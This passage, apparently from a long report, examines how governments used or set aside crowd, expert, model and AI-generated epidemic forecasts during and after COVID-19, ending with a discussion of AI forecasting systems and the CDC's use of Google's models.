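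Two months later, Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II Update* (2023) listed the ways the forecasts were already helping. The crowd expected COVID-19 admissions to keep falling, thought a second influenza peak was unlikely, and expected the federal government to hand vaccine distribution to the private market in late summer. Metaculus said that officials could plan and allocate resources better as a result.

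These are mostly forecasts that nothing alarming would happen. Such a forecast can be valuable if it lets a department stop preparing for something, as the field hospitals showed. But Metaculus doesn't name any preparations that Virginia stopped or any money that the state moved.

On 30 September 2023, Metaculus told forecasters that Virginia's officials had finished consulting the forecasts and would receive no more data. The tournament continued without them. The health department's list of its tournaments, last updated in June 2024, shows none after this one, so the partnership probably ended well before 2026.

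### The expert surveys of early 2020

The crowd forecasts with the best chance of affecting a major decision came much earlier, in the expert surveys that state and federal health agencies received between February and May 2020. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed 41 infectious disease modellers weekly for 13 weeks, with about 19 taking part each week, and gave every expert equal weight.

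On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The eventual number was about 337,000. Federal agencies had this forecast ten days before IHME published the far more optimistic projection that the White House used.

The experts were much worse at predicting the next few days. In the first four surveys, their median forecasts of reported cases were on average 51% too low. UnHerd described one question on which the average guess was 20,000 cases and the answer was 122,653. Only three experts had included that number in their worst case. Their forecasts improved after McAndrew and Reich began giving the experts weekly feedback in March.

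Some questions were about decisions that governors were making at the time. On 27 April, the experts predicted about 1,040 new cases a day in Georgia by mid-May if the state kept loosening its restrictions, and 490 if it did not. The actual number was about 600. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* treats the second scenario as what happened, because Georgia extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk on 30 April. But the state let the order expire for everyone else that night and had already reopened gyms and restaurants. A more natural reading is that Georgia loosened its restrictions and the experts overestimated the effect, at least in the short term.

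A governor who wanted to reopen would have been right to doubt that forecast, but there is no sign that Georgia's governor saw it. No agency has said that it used the surveys.

### Good Judgment, Johns Hopkins and Cosmic Bazaar

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had the most famous forecasters, whom it calls superforecasters. Most of them had ranked in the top 1% to 2% for accuracy in a series of contests that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid the company to publish regular COVID-19 forecasts. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, lists the contract at $75,500. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* that it hoped the forecasts would improve planning by health security professionals and the public. Anyone could read the forecasts, including officials, but nobody has documented a government decision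 that relied on them.

The Johns Hopkins project had hundreds of experienced disease forecasters and a dashboard for policymakers before the pandemic began, but its forecasting contest ended in March 2020, just as governments were making their largest decisions. In the final round, the crowd correctly predicted that the new coronavirus would spread explosively. Sell and colleagues recommend keeping such a crowd permanently available, and say researchers still need to find out how to turn its forecasts into action.

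The people who wrote the forecasting questions found that harder than any other part of their work. They could ask only about places that published reliable disease figures on time, because otherwise nobody could score the forecasts. The countries with the poorest disease surveillance, which had the most to gain from forecasts, were therefore the hardest to ask about.

In April 2020 the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a website where civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff forecast events from public information. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 people took part regularly. The questions covered how far COVID-19 rates would fall, as well as topics such as Taiwan and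 Arctic ice.

The government created the site to improve its intelligence analysis, not to manage the pandemic. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment ran it, according to INFER (2023), an American crowd forecasting programme that worked with the site. The site's forecasts are secret. A former intelligence officer wrote in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* that it was probably too early to assess the site's impact.

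Robert Harrison moved from a senior post in the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation to the pandemic response, and led analysis at the Covid-19 Taskforce from October 2020 to February 2022. His background should have made him unusually open to crowd forecasting. *Witness Statement of Robert Harrison* (Harrison, 2025), submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes the products his team gave decision-makers, such as data packs, long-range scenarios and reports on other countries. It doesn't list crowd forecasts among them. Someone may have mentioned one in a meeting, but crowd forecasts were evidently not a regular part of the advice.

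Ministers wanted an independent challenge to their advisers. In June 2021, when a consensus was forming to delay the last step of reopening, they asked Harrison's team to make the strongest possible case for going ahead and to have a panel test it. The results went into the papers for ministers, who still chose to delay. A crowd could have given ministers probabilities for the assumptions a safe reopening depended on, but they turned to their own analysts.

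### Did people forecast better than models?

Officials who already had model forecasts of cases needed a reason to consult a crowd as well. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine compared crowd and model forecasts in Germany and Poland between October 2020 and March 2021. They recruited 32 volunteers for the crowd, about half of them self-described experts. Most dropped out after one round, and the typical crowd forecast combined predictions from only six people.

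Two weeks ahead, this small crowd's forecasts had 11% less error than the combined models for cases but 26% more for deaths. The volunteers may have done better on cases because they could take account of news such as Germany's partial lockdown in November, and they adjusted to the new trend faster than the models did. Deaths depend more on the delay between catching the virus and dying, which a model can calculate. The volunteers were also badly overconfident. Their 90% intervals for cases contained only 55% of the outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

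*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) compared crowd forecasts of national cases and deaths in the US with those of the US hub's combined models. The crowd was 404 people on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, who made their forecasts in the first half of 2021. Their average error was 33.5% for cases, against 32.8% for the combined models, and 7% for deaths, against 10%. Each average is based on six forecasts, so neither difference means much.

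McAndrew and colleagues used the same surveys to test whether combining human forecasts with model forecasts would improve accuracy. It did for cases but not for deaths. But 71% of the human forecasts and 34% of the model forecasts were missing, and the clearest improvement came from one of several methods the researchers tried for filling the gaps. When they used only forecasters who had answered every question, the gain was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The researchers call their results exploratory.

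*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues), a British follow-up to the German and Polish study, concluded that people and models can produce forecasts of similar quality. Bosse declared part-time employment at Metaculus, but the conclusion is modest and agrees with the other evidence.

If crowd and model forecasts are about equally accurate, a government has little reason to ask a crowd to predict case numbers, because a model can produce thousands of local forecasts every week, while each human forecast takes someone several minutes. A crowd is more useful for questions that no model has been built to answer, or for noticing that a model has gone wrong.

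In December 2021, many Metaculus forecasters rejected the CDC's first estimate of Omicron's share of American cases because they thought the variant could not have grown so fast. The CDC later cut its estimate sharply. Metaculus forecasters had also been predicting whether Omicron would prove less deadly than Delta. They put the chance at 67% on 21 December, the day after the British Cabinet met to consider new restrictions, and at 80% two days later, after two studies had found a lower risk of hospital admission.

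The published British scenarios gave no probability that Omicron was milder, and the crowd forecast came close to providing one. There is no evidence that British ministers saw the forecast, and it would have helped them less than it seems. SPI-M-O's calculations showed that the number of hospital admissions depended on how much milder Omicron was, but the crowd had been asked only whether it was less deadly.

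## Why did officials use some forecasts and set others aside?

Officials received far more forecasts during the pandemic than they could have acted on. Records of individual decisions rarely show why officials used one forecast and ignored another, so researchers have asked officials and modellers directly.

### What officials said they needed

Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) ran a worldwide survey for *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*. Of the 143 people who enrolled, 105 said they had taken part in COVID-19 policy discussions, in 46 countries. They also interviewed 13 people and analysed the answers of the 11 who had dealt with forecasts.

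Few politicians took part in the survey. The sample probably over-represents people who like models, because the researchers recruited partly through professional networks and at a modelling conference in Bangkok. They ran the survey from September 2024 to March 2025, so some respondents were recalling events from nearly five years earlier.

Interviewees said forecasts helped most with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to order more tests or approve a vaccine purchase. They seldom needed a precise number. A senior health official in Iceland said decision-makers would ask whether things were going to be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". In every income group, respondents received policy briefs and graphs less often than they wanted, and scientific papers more often.

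Many officials also trusted a forecast because they knew the modellers or their earlier work. In high-income, lower-middle-income and low-income countries, the most common reason for confidence was familiarity with the modellers' earlier work. In upper-middle-income countries, 11 of 12 respondents named direct contact with the modellers as a reason.

Three interviewees described how officials used forecasts. Iceland's health officials had no modellers of their own and relied on a university team, whose projections of hospital admissions helped the officials justify rapidly expanding intensive care. In Malawi, officials used forecasts to decide where to put treatment centres and which townships and workers, such as vendors and truck drivers, needed support. In Madagascar, officials used daily forecasts to move ambulances and manage the flow of patients.

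Each example depends on one anonymous person's memory. The ambulance example is the most believable case of forecasts changing what officials did. Moving an ambulance costs little and officials can move it back the next day, so under the cost-loss rule even a small change in the forecast can be reason enough to move one. The Icelandic official's account is harder to interpret, because officials can use a projection to justify a decision they have already made.

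Answers differed a great deal between richer and poorer countries:

| Country income | Gained confidence from explicit uncertainty | Did not understand the modelling methods | Most common barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 of 25 | 1 of 33 | Forecasts not relevant to their setting |
| Upper-middle | 10 of 12 | 0 of 14 | Late delivery |
| Lower-middle | 12 of 35 | 13 of 50 | Too many limitations in the forecasts |
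| Low | 3 of 13 | 4 of 19 | Colleagues did not understand the methods or the forecasts |

These groups are too small for precise comparisons, but the gap in the first column is unlikely to be due to chance. Interviewees in poorer countries said they judged a forecast more by its source than by its statistics. They may also have had less opportunity to get used to uncertainty ranges, which modellers gave them much less often.

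### Other surveys

American officials made little use of forecasts before the pandemic. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 39 public health practitioners who planned for influenza outbreaks. Eighteen used models of some kind, and eighteen had seen an influenza forecast in the past year. Seven said that they or their colleagues had looked at forecasts from Columbia University, where the researchers worked, but only two had used them in a decision. One respondent had not known that such models existed.

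Interest in modelling has grown since then. In the later survey of states and territories, most expected it to help them in the next emergency, though that does not show they had already used it. *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19*, published in 2026, still describes the evidence about which projects helped American decision-makers as limited and largely anecdotal.

Modellers tend to report more influence than policy documents show. For *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making* (2025), van Kleef, Van Bortel and colleagues asked teams in Britain, France, Belgium and Italy about 66 of their own pandemic studies. The teams believed that 51 had supported official recommendations, but the researchers found citations to only 34 in a database of policy documents. Officials may have used some studies without citing them, and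 may have cited others that did not affect a decision.

There is no good measure of how useful forecasts were to decision-makers. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, a 2025 review, covers 33 articles that discuss whether modelling helped decision-makers, and none of them assessed this objectively. The surveys are therefore better evidence of the obstacles to using forecasts than of how often forecasts helped.

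### Wrong questions and late answers

Modellers often forecast what the available data allow, which may not be what officials need to make a decision. *One year of modeling and forecasting COVID-19 transmission to support policymakers* reports that Connecticut officials found national forecasting tools could not always answer their questions. A local team built the officials a model to compare the policies they were considering.

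The forecasts officials need also change over time. An Australian interviewee told Christen and colleagues that attention there had moved from intensive care to hospital admissions and staff absences during the Omicron wave. Even perfect forecasts of intensive care would have become less useful.

Officials are partly responsible for this problem. Jit, Ainslie and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections On Epidemiological Modeling To Inform Policy During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, quote Medley's remark that politicians are "very reluctant" to discuss trade-offs openly, which leaves modellers to produce an array of outputs. Modellers can't work out when to close schools unless ministers say how many lost school days they would accept to keep a hospital bed free.

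A relevant forecast can also arrive too late. Jit and colleagues, who advised governments in seven West European countries, say that COVID-19 forecasts were reliable for only a few weeks. If a four-week forecast takes two weeks to reach the person who needs it, the two weeks it predicted most accurately have already passed.

Some delays came from how the modelling teams worked. *Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) describes a March 2023 workshop for 27 people from the British modelling effort. Teams had relied on one or two people for key tasks, and the work was so urgent that they struggled to train anyone else. If one of those people fell ill or left, the forecast might be late or not appear.

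### Data that nobody had collected

Late or incomplete data make forecasts less accurate and give officials a good reason to distrust them. The official in Madagascar blamed the country's forecasting problems entirely on late data. In van Kleef and colleagues' survey, teams lacked data they needed for 40 of the 66 studies. These gaps were most common in studies that tried to anticipate the course of the epidemic, affecting 22 of 24.

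Forecasters most often lacked current data on how many people each person was meeting. In 27 studies, one reason was that nobody had collected the data. This gap helps explain why forecasters missed so many turning points. If people start seeing their friends again, a forecaster without contact data finds out only when the new infections appear in the case counts, which officials can see too.

### Uncertainty on both sides of the threshold

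A forecast range often includes outcomes that call for opposite decisions. For example, a hypothetical hospital has 200 beds for COVID-19 patients, and the median forecast for next month's peak is 180 patients, with a 95% interval of 120 to 270. A manager who looks at the median will conclude that there are enough beds, but one who looks at the interval may decide that the forecast is no help, since it includes both 80 spare beds and a shortage of 70.

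Both managers would be wrong. If the uncertainty is skewed in the typical way, with a wider range above the median than below it, the chance of needing more than 200 beds is about 30%. If opening extra beds is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 20%, the manager should open them. A manager can decide despite a wide interval, but needs two numbers that forecasts rarely included: the probability of exceeding the hospital's limit and the level of risk that justifies acting.

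Many officials had neither number. Someone at an international organisation told Christen and colleagues that labels such as "high certainty" and "low certainty" were more intuitive than statistical ranges. But these labels don't solve the manager's problem, because even when a forecaster is highly certain that the risk is close to 30%, the manager still needs to know whether 30% is high enough to act on.

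### Nobody to explain the forecast

Few officials have time to study a model's assumptions, so they depend on someone who has studied them. British ministers, who often confused scenarios with forecasts, had Whitty and Vallance to explain them, while officials elsewhere sometimes had only a website. Interviewees told Christen and colleagues that technically sound forecasts could be confusing without an expert to answer questions. Some had seen colleagues actively resist foreign models, which those colleagues thought outsiders had imposed without understanding local data.

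Jit and colleagues say that two-way communication between modellers and policymakers is critical. When the two groups did not meet, modellers sometimes never learned how policymakers had used their results.

Relying on familiar people has a drawback, because the modeller an official knows is not necessarily the most accurate one. Ensembles are usually more accurate than single models, but they have no single author whom a minister can consult. Kerr and colleagues suggest that modelling hubs can act as a central point of contact, which would help if officials came to know the people who run them. Building those relationships takes years, and participants in the British workshop described short-term contracts, exhaustion and colleagues leaving the field. When a trusted modeller leaves, officials may lose their main reason for trusting the model.

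### Nobody responsible for acting

An official can understand and believe a forecast but have no power to act on it. One interviewee at an international organisation described the job as "reporting upwards" on whether cases were rising in each region. Similarly, the CDC published the American hubs' forecasts, but governors controlled most restrictions.

If a forecast goes to everyone, each recipient can assume that somebody else will respond. The ambulance forecasts in Madagascar avoided this problem because somebody was already running the ambulance service every day. Hadley, Rich and colleagues note in *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (2025) that many countries put together their links between scientists and policymakers only after the pandemic began, and that no international standard yet exists for how modelling should guide policy in a health crisis.

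The evidence that officials set forecasts aside because they lacked the authority to act is mostly indirect. Christen and colleagues' published results show what respondents thought was wrong with the forecasts and with people's understanding of them, but not how often respondents lacked that authority.

### The political cost

Ministers have a reason to wait until hospitals are full before acting on a forecast, even when they believe it. Closing restaurants does visible harm immediately, but nobody sees the deaths it prevents, so the forecast looks wrong if the restrictions work. If ministers wait and the forecast proves right, the public can at least see why restrictions are necessary.

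Surveys probably understate this political barrier because politicians seldom answer them. The officials who do answer are more likely to complain about late data, which they deal with every day. In decisions about lockdowns, political consequences may well have mattered more than any technical barrier. In December 2021, for example, opposition within Johnson's own party would have made new restrictions very hard to impose, however well the modellers presented their case.

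### Experiments on how policymakers revise their beliefs

An experiment can show how people respond to evidence, rather than relying on what they say about themselves, as surveys do. Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran one for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* with 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies and development banks.

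The researchers compared their answers with a standard rule for combining an old belief with a new result:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (new result − old belief)

The weight *k* depends on how uncertain each of the two is:

*k* = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of new result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, and a new study finds 5. If the belief and the study are equally uncertain, the weight given to the study, *k*, is 0.5, and the official should now expect 4 points. If the study's margin of error is twice as wide, its variance is four times as large, so *k* falls to 0.2 and the official should expect 3.4 points.

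Participants first gave probabilities for the effects of cash payments and school meals on enrolment. They then saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had expected, with narrow intervals, wide intervals or none. They gave more weight to good news than to bad. They also paid too little attention to the width of the interval, though this result was statistically clear in only one of three analyses. Policymakers did not clearly differ from researchers in either respect, but they began with higher expectations and more confidence, despite knowing less about the programmes.

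Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for someone who followed the rule. The biased person's 95% range would also be 31% too narrow.

In another part of the experiment, 308 people divided money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choice. The share they gave to cash payments was about 7 percentage points higher when the estimated effects of those payments were one point higher, and about 8 percentage points lower when the intervals were wide. So people took uncertainty into account when they spent money, although they had adjusted their beliefs for it too little.

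It is unclear how much of this applies to a pandemic. The participants were not working in an emergency, and they were judging aid programmes that many of them probably hoped would succeed. If officials also favour good news about epidemics, they would have given too much weight to projections like IHME's early ones, which were far too optimistic. But Cuomo planned for numbers far above what New York needed, so officials can't all have had this bias. The finding about intervals is more likely to apply, because it concerns how people read statistical ranges, and epidemic forecasts use similar ranges.

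Evidence can change what officials do when it comes with an easy next step. Vivalt and Coville describe an experiment from *How Research Affects Policy*, in which Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told Brazilian mayors that reminder letters to taxpayers work and gave them template letters to send. A forecast that hospitals will fill up does not give officials a ready-made response like this.

### How the public reacts when projections change

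Officials also have to consider what happens to public trust if a number they announce later changes. In May and June 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults, varying who criticised COVID-19 models and how much uncertainty people heard about.

Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down could increase support for science-based policies in the short term, but learning that a projection had been reversed could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Criticism from Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people expected Democrats to defend the models.

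Politicians have an incentive to present modellers' estimates confidently, because doing so helps them win support for a restriction today and does damage only if the modellers later revise them. Modellers often revised their COVID-19 estimates, as with IHME's early projections of American deaths and the CDC's first estimate of Omicron's share of cases.

The experiments suggest that an official who is reluctant to publish a forecast may have a valid concern. But they measured only what Americans said in a survey early in the pandemic, when opinions about the models were already dividing along party lines. They don't show whether people obeyed fewer rules after a revision, or how officials behaved.

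### When officials are right to discount a forecast

Officials should sometimes ignore forecasts, although modellers usually describe unused forecasts as a failure of communication or politics. Under the updating rule, *k* should be small when a forecast is much less certain than what the official already knows. American case forecasts were badly overconfident at the start of each large wave, so a governor who gave them little weight at those times was right to do so.

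Officials should also give little weight to a forecast that only extends a trend they have already seen. A health director who has studied the case counts would be counting the same data twice if they treated such a forecast as new evidence.

Sometimes a forecast doesn't suit the country. An Icelandic official said international models were hard to apply there because the small population made daily numbers jump up and down "like a sawtooth." Waiting can also be sensible, even when the forecast is good, if postponing the decision would do little harm and better data are due within days.

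Jit and colleagues accept a broader version of this argument, that people should not usually judge a model by whether a government made a particular decision, since decisions also depend on economic and political outcomes that most epidemic models left out. Combining epidemic and economic models might have helped, but Bonnet (2024), in *A Scoping Review and Taxonomy of Epidemiological-Macroeconomic Models of COVID-19*, cites some evidence that officials disregarded combined models because they did not trust them.

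Any official can misuse these arguments to dismiss an unwelcome forecast. A fair test is whether the same official would have dismissed an equally uncertain forecast that supported the existing plan. A government fails this test if it demands certainty before imposing restrictions but lifts them because of one optimistic projection.

### Communication, embedded modellers or triggers

Researchers disagree about what to change, partly because they have different barriers in mind.

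Some want modellers to explain their results better. Christen and colleagues recommend simpler tools that suit different users, and training before the next emergency. In a follow-up with online workers, Vivalt and Coville found that people judged precision somewhat better from a study's sample size than from an equivalent interval. Nguyen (2024) goes further, arguing that advisers should use their judgement to translate model results into statements about the real world, and tell officials what they think and why, as well as what their models show. That would have helped ministers who received scenarios without probabilities. Modellers already use judgement when they choose their assumptions, and officials would at least hear what that judgement was, though the advice could become more subjective.

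Clearer communication can't help an official who has been sent the wrong forecast or has no power to act. So Christen and colleagues also recommend placing modellers inside disease surveillance units and emergency centres, and Sherratt and colleagues want permanent joint posts between universities and government. These modellers would hear about decisions early and learn what is wrong with the data. They might also adopt the government's view of what is possible, as Ferguson may have done in March 2020 when he told Riley that there was no appetite for strict measures. Embedding can also give a few modellers more access to officials than others have. Some participants at the British workshop said they had been shut out of meetings where officials discussed their work.

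Agreeing on triggers in advance addresses political backlash and unclear responsibility more directly. Officials decide what they will do at a given level of risk before they know who will be angry about it. Triggers also suit the yes-or-no choices that Christen and colleagues' interviewees described. But to set one, politicians have to state the trade-off that Medley says they avoid discussing. A trigger can also become obsolete when a new variant appears, and ministers can ignore it, as Victoria's did when they waited an extra day to reopen.

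Triggers are therefore most promising for decisions where people already agree on the aim, such as when to open a surge ward or postpone routine operations. For lockdowns, embedded modellers are probably more useful, because people disagree about the aim and ministers need someone who can answer new questions quickly. Better communication is the cheapest remedy and would help with both kinds of decision, but it is the least likely to persuade a minister to make a decision they have political reasons to avoid.

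No one has tested these remedies against one another. Christen and colleagues suggest studying how officials use forecasts during emergency exercises, such as the World Health Organization's Polaris. Organisers could give every team the same forecast, add a modeller to some teams and give others a pre-agreed trigger for action, then compare the teams' decisions.

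## Would AI-generated forecasts be easier for governments to use in a crisis?

Several of the barriers officials met during the pandemic arose because too few modellers could build a forecast, fit it to one government's question and deliver it in time. By late 2026, AI systems could do much of this work. Some answer questions about future events, as the crowd on Metaculus does. Others write epidemic forecasting software, which used to take a university team.

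### How an AI system answers a forecasting question

Most AI forecasters rely on a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text. The developer adds a second program that leads the model through a long process of research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls this second program a scaffold.

Metaculus publishes the instructions for its own fairly simple bots. A research tool first gathers and summarises recent news. The language model then receives the date, the summary, the question, some background and the exact rules for deciding the answer. Before giving a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the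 status quo". This is good advice for most questions, but at the start of an epidemic wave it could lead to the same mistake that human modellers kept making.

The system from Cassi, an AI forecasting company, breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards material that is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final number.

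### Results against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of how well AI systems forecast events whose outcomes are not yet known. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best AI system. In July 2026 the organisers reported, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and depend more on judgement than on looking up data.

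Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were competing against a fixed human baseline. The superforecasters had answered their questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems were answering different ones. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls a serious attempt to solve the problem, but the institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

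Metaculus avoids this problem by giving its AI and human forecasters the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of the ten best bots with ten "Pros", forecasters it pays to serve as the human benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' scores, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
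| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual Pros still beat the best individual bots in the summer, taking the top four places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but the leaderboard is public.

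AI therefore forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the world, mostly in business, politics and technology. These contests have hardly tested it under the conditions an official would face in a fast-moving epidemic.

### AI that writes epidemic models

Google's system, called Empirical Research Assistance, has had a much more relevant test. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, explain how it works:

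1. The researchers give a language model a description of the task, past hospital data and a measure of success, here the weighted interval score.
2. The language model writes a forecasting program.
3. The system runs the program on past weeks and scores it.
4. It chooses a program to improve, usually a high-scoring one but sometimes one it has explored little. Greece's Eva struck a similar balance when it chose travellers to test.
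5. The language model rewrites that program, and the cycle repeats. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

The researchers also asked the system to combine pairs of models that human teams had entered in the US COVID-19 hub, using descriptions of those models. Of the 26 hybrids, 11 did better than both of the models they came from. One successful hybrid joined a model of how infections lead to further infections with a statistical model that follows recent trends.

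Google's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024–25 season, made after the season ended, had 11% less error than the CDC hub's ensemble. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) found that virtually all of this advantage came from better data. Hospitals often correct their counts later, and Google's programs used the corrected numbers, while the hub's teams had worked from the first reports. The two sets of forecasts were equally accurate where the latest count had changed by 1% or less, but Google's had 31% less error where it had changed by more than a quarter.

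Google then submitted forecasts to the CDC hubs in real time, so it had the same information as the other forecasters. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025–26 season a combination of AI-written models matched or beat the hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a common respiratory virus. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, is a co-author of the paper and a consultant on the project, according to Google Research (2026). His involvement is less of a concern because Google submitted its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, and because Bracher and Funk, who had exposed the flaw in the earlier test, accept the new result. They warn, however, that a model's ranking can change a great deal from one season to the next.

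Other AI methods have also done well. Influpaint adapts a technique best known for generating pictures to fill in the missing part of an influenza season, much as an image program fills in the missing part of a photograph. In 2024–25 it had the lowest average error of 36 models in the CDC's influenza challenge, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), but it ranked 11th on a relative measure that is less affected by the places with the most admissions.

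*Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* describes PandemicLLM, a language model that forecasts by reading policies and other non-numerical information along with the usual data. This might help with a known weakness of epidemic models, whose forecasts were slower than people's to reflect news of a lockdown. Tests on past epidemics need care, though, because a language model's training data may include how they ended.

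*EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that assesses the evidence about an outbreak and chooses among several forecasting models. In one trial on past data, the agent predicted a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice. One outbreak isn't enough to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### How the CDC uses Google's forecasts

The CDC now routinely publishes AI-generated forecasts. The influenza ensemble in the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups, including Google's and Influpaint's. Google's model still appeared in CDC (2026) charts at the end of May.

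The CDC considers these forecasts when it tells the public what to expect, but neither the CDC nor Google names a hospital or health department that did anything differently because of them. The CDC's main forecast is the median of all 37 models, so even an excellent model from Google can hardly change it.

The February forecast still gave a wide range of 4,100 to 24,000 national admissions for the week ending 28 February, and the CDC warned that accuracy had again fallen when admissions were changing rapidly. A hospital manager reading it would have faced the same difficulty as in 2021.

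### Faster answers to more questions

AI would help most by shortening delays, such as the weeks each round of the US Scenario Modeling Hub took. Aygün and colleagues say their system cuts the time to explore a set of modelling ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that reviews the literature, builds and runs an epidemic model and writes up the results for about $1.57 a study. That price doesn't include having a person check the work, and in a crisis the check could easily take longer than the study.

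Hiring superforecasters also costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An AI system can take a new question at any hour. The manager of a hospital with 200 beds could ask it every morning for the chance of needing more than 200, instead of working it out from a national range. Governments with no modellers of their own would gain the most, but British teams that depended on one or two exhausted people would have gained too.

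Ministers considering a lockdown need an estimate of what will happen *if* they act, which is harder to produce than an ordinary forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

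Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose half of all epidemics are severe and each put 10,000 people in hospital, while the other half are mild and each put 2,000 there. Closing schools always prevents 1,000 admissions. Governments close schools in eight out of ten severe epidemics and two out of ten mild ones.

| | Average admissions |
|---|---|
| Epidemics in which schools close | 7,400 |
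| Epidemics in which schools stay open | 3,600 |

Correct forecasts of 7,400 likely admissions if schools close and 3,600 if they stay open may lead someone to conclude that closing schools doubles the number of patients. Asking separately about severe and mild epidemics avoids this mistake, because schools are more likely to close in severe ones. Ten such factors with two values each produce 1,024 combinations. An AI system could forecast them all, which no human team would do. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position after changing one thing.

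In an epidemic model, the modeller states how much closing schools reduces contact between people, and anyone can dispute the number. AI that writes such models quickly may therefore be more useful to a minister than AI that gives a forecast directly.

### Data, authority and political cost

AI can't recover a hospital count that nobody has reported. Bracher and Funk's correction shows how much forecasts depend on good data, since Google's advantage over the human teams disappeared where both had worked from equally good numbers. Google's system did well in the "cold start" test for RSV, where it had little past data to learn from, but it still needed current reports.

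Those reports can be late or incomplete. PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) noted that by 31 October 2025 the CDC had not updated its respiratory virus data since 26 September. PopHIVE filled some of that gap with electronic health records and Google searches. For the CDC's February 2026 forecast, fewer than 80% of hospitals in each of 26 states, including California, Texas, Florida and New York, had sent complete data for the latest week. AI systems could combine sources like PopHIVE's faster than people can, but they could still only estimate the admissions that hospitals had not reported.

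Faster forecasts from AI also don't make restrictions less politically risky or give the CDC the power to close a restaurant. If AI leads to many more officials receiving many more forecasts, each official may find it even easier to assume that somebody else will act.

Because AI-generated forecasts are quick and easy to produce, a minister who dislikes an answer could reword the question and ask again until a more convenient answer appears. SPI-M-O's members were too few and too busy to keep answering the same question, and they would have noticed that it was being reworded.

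### Trust and explanation

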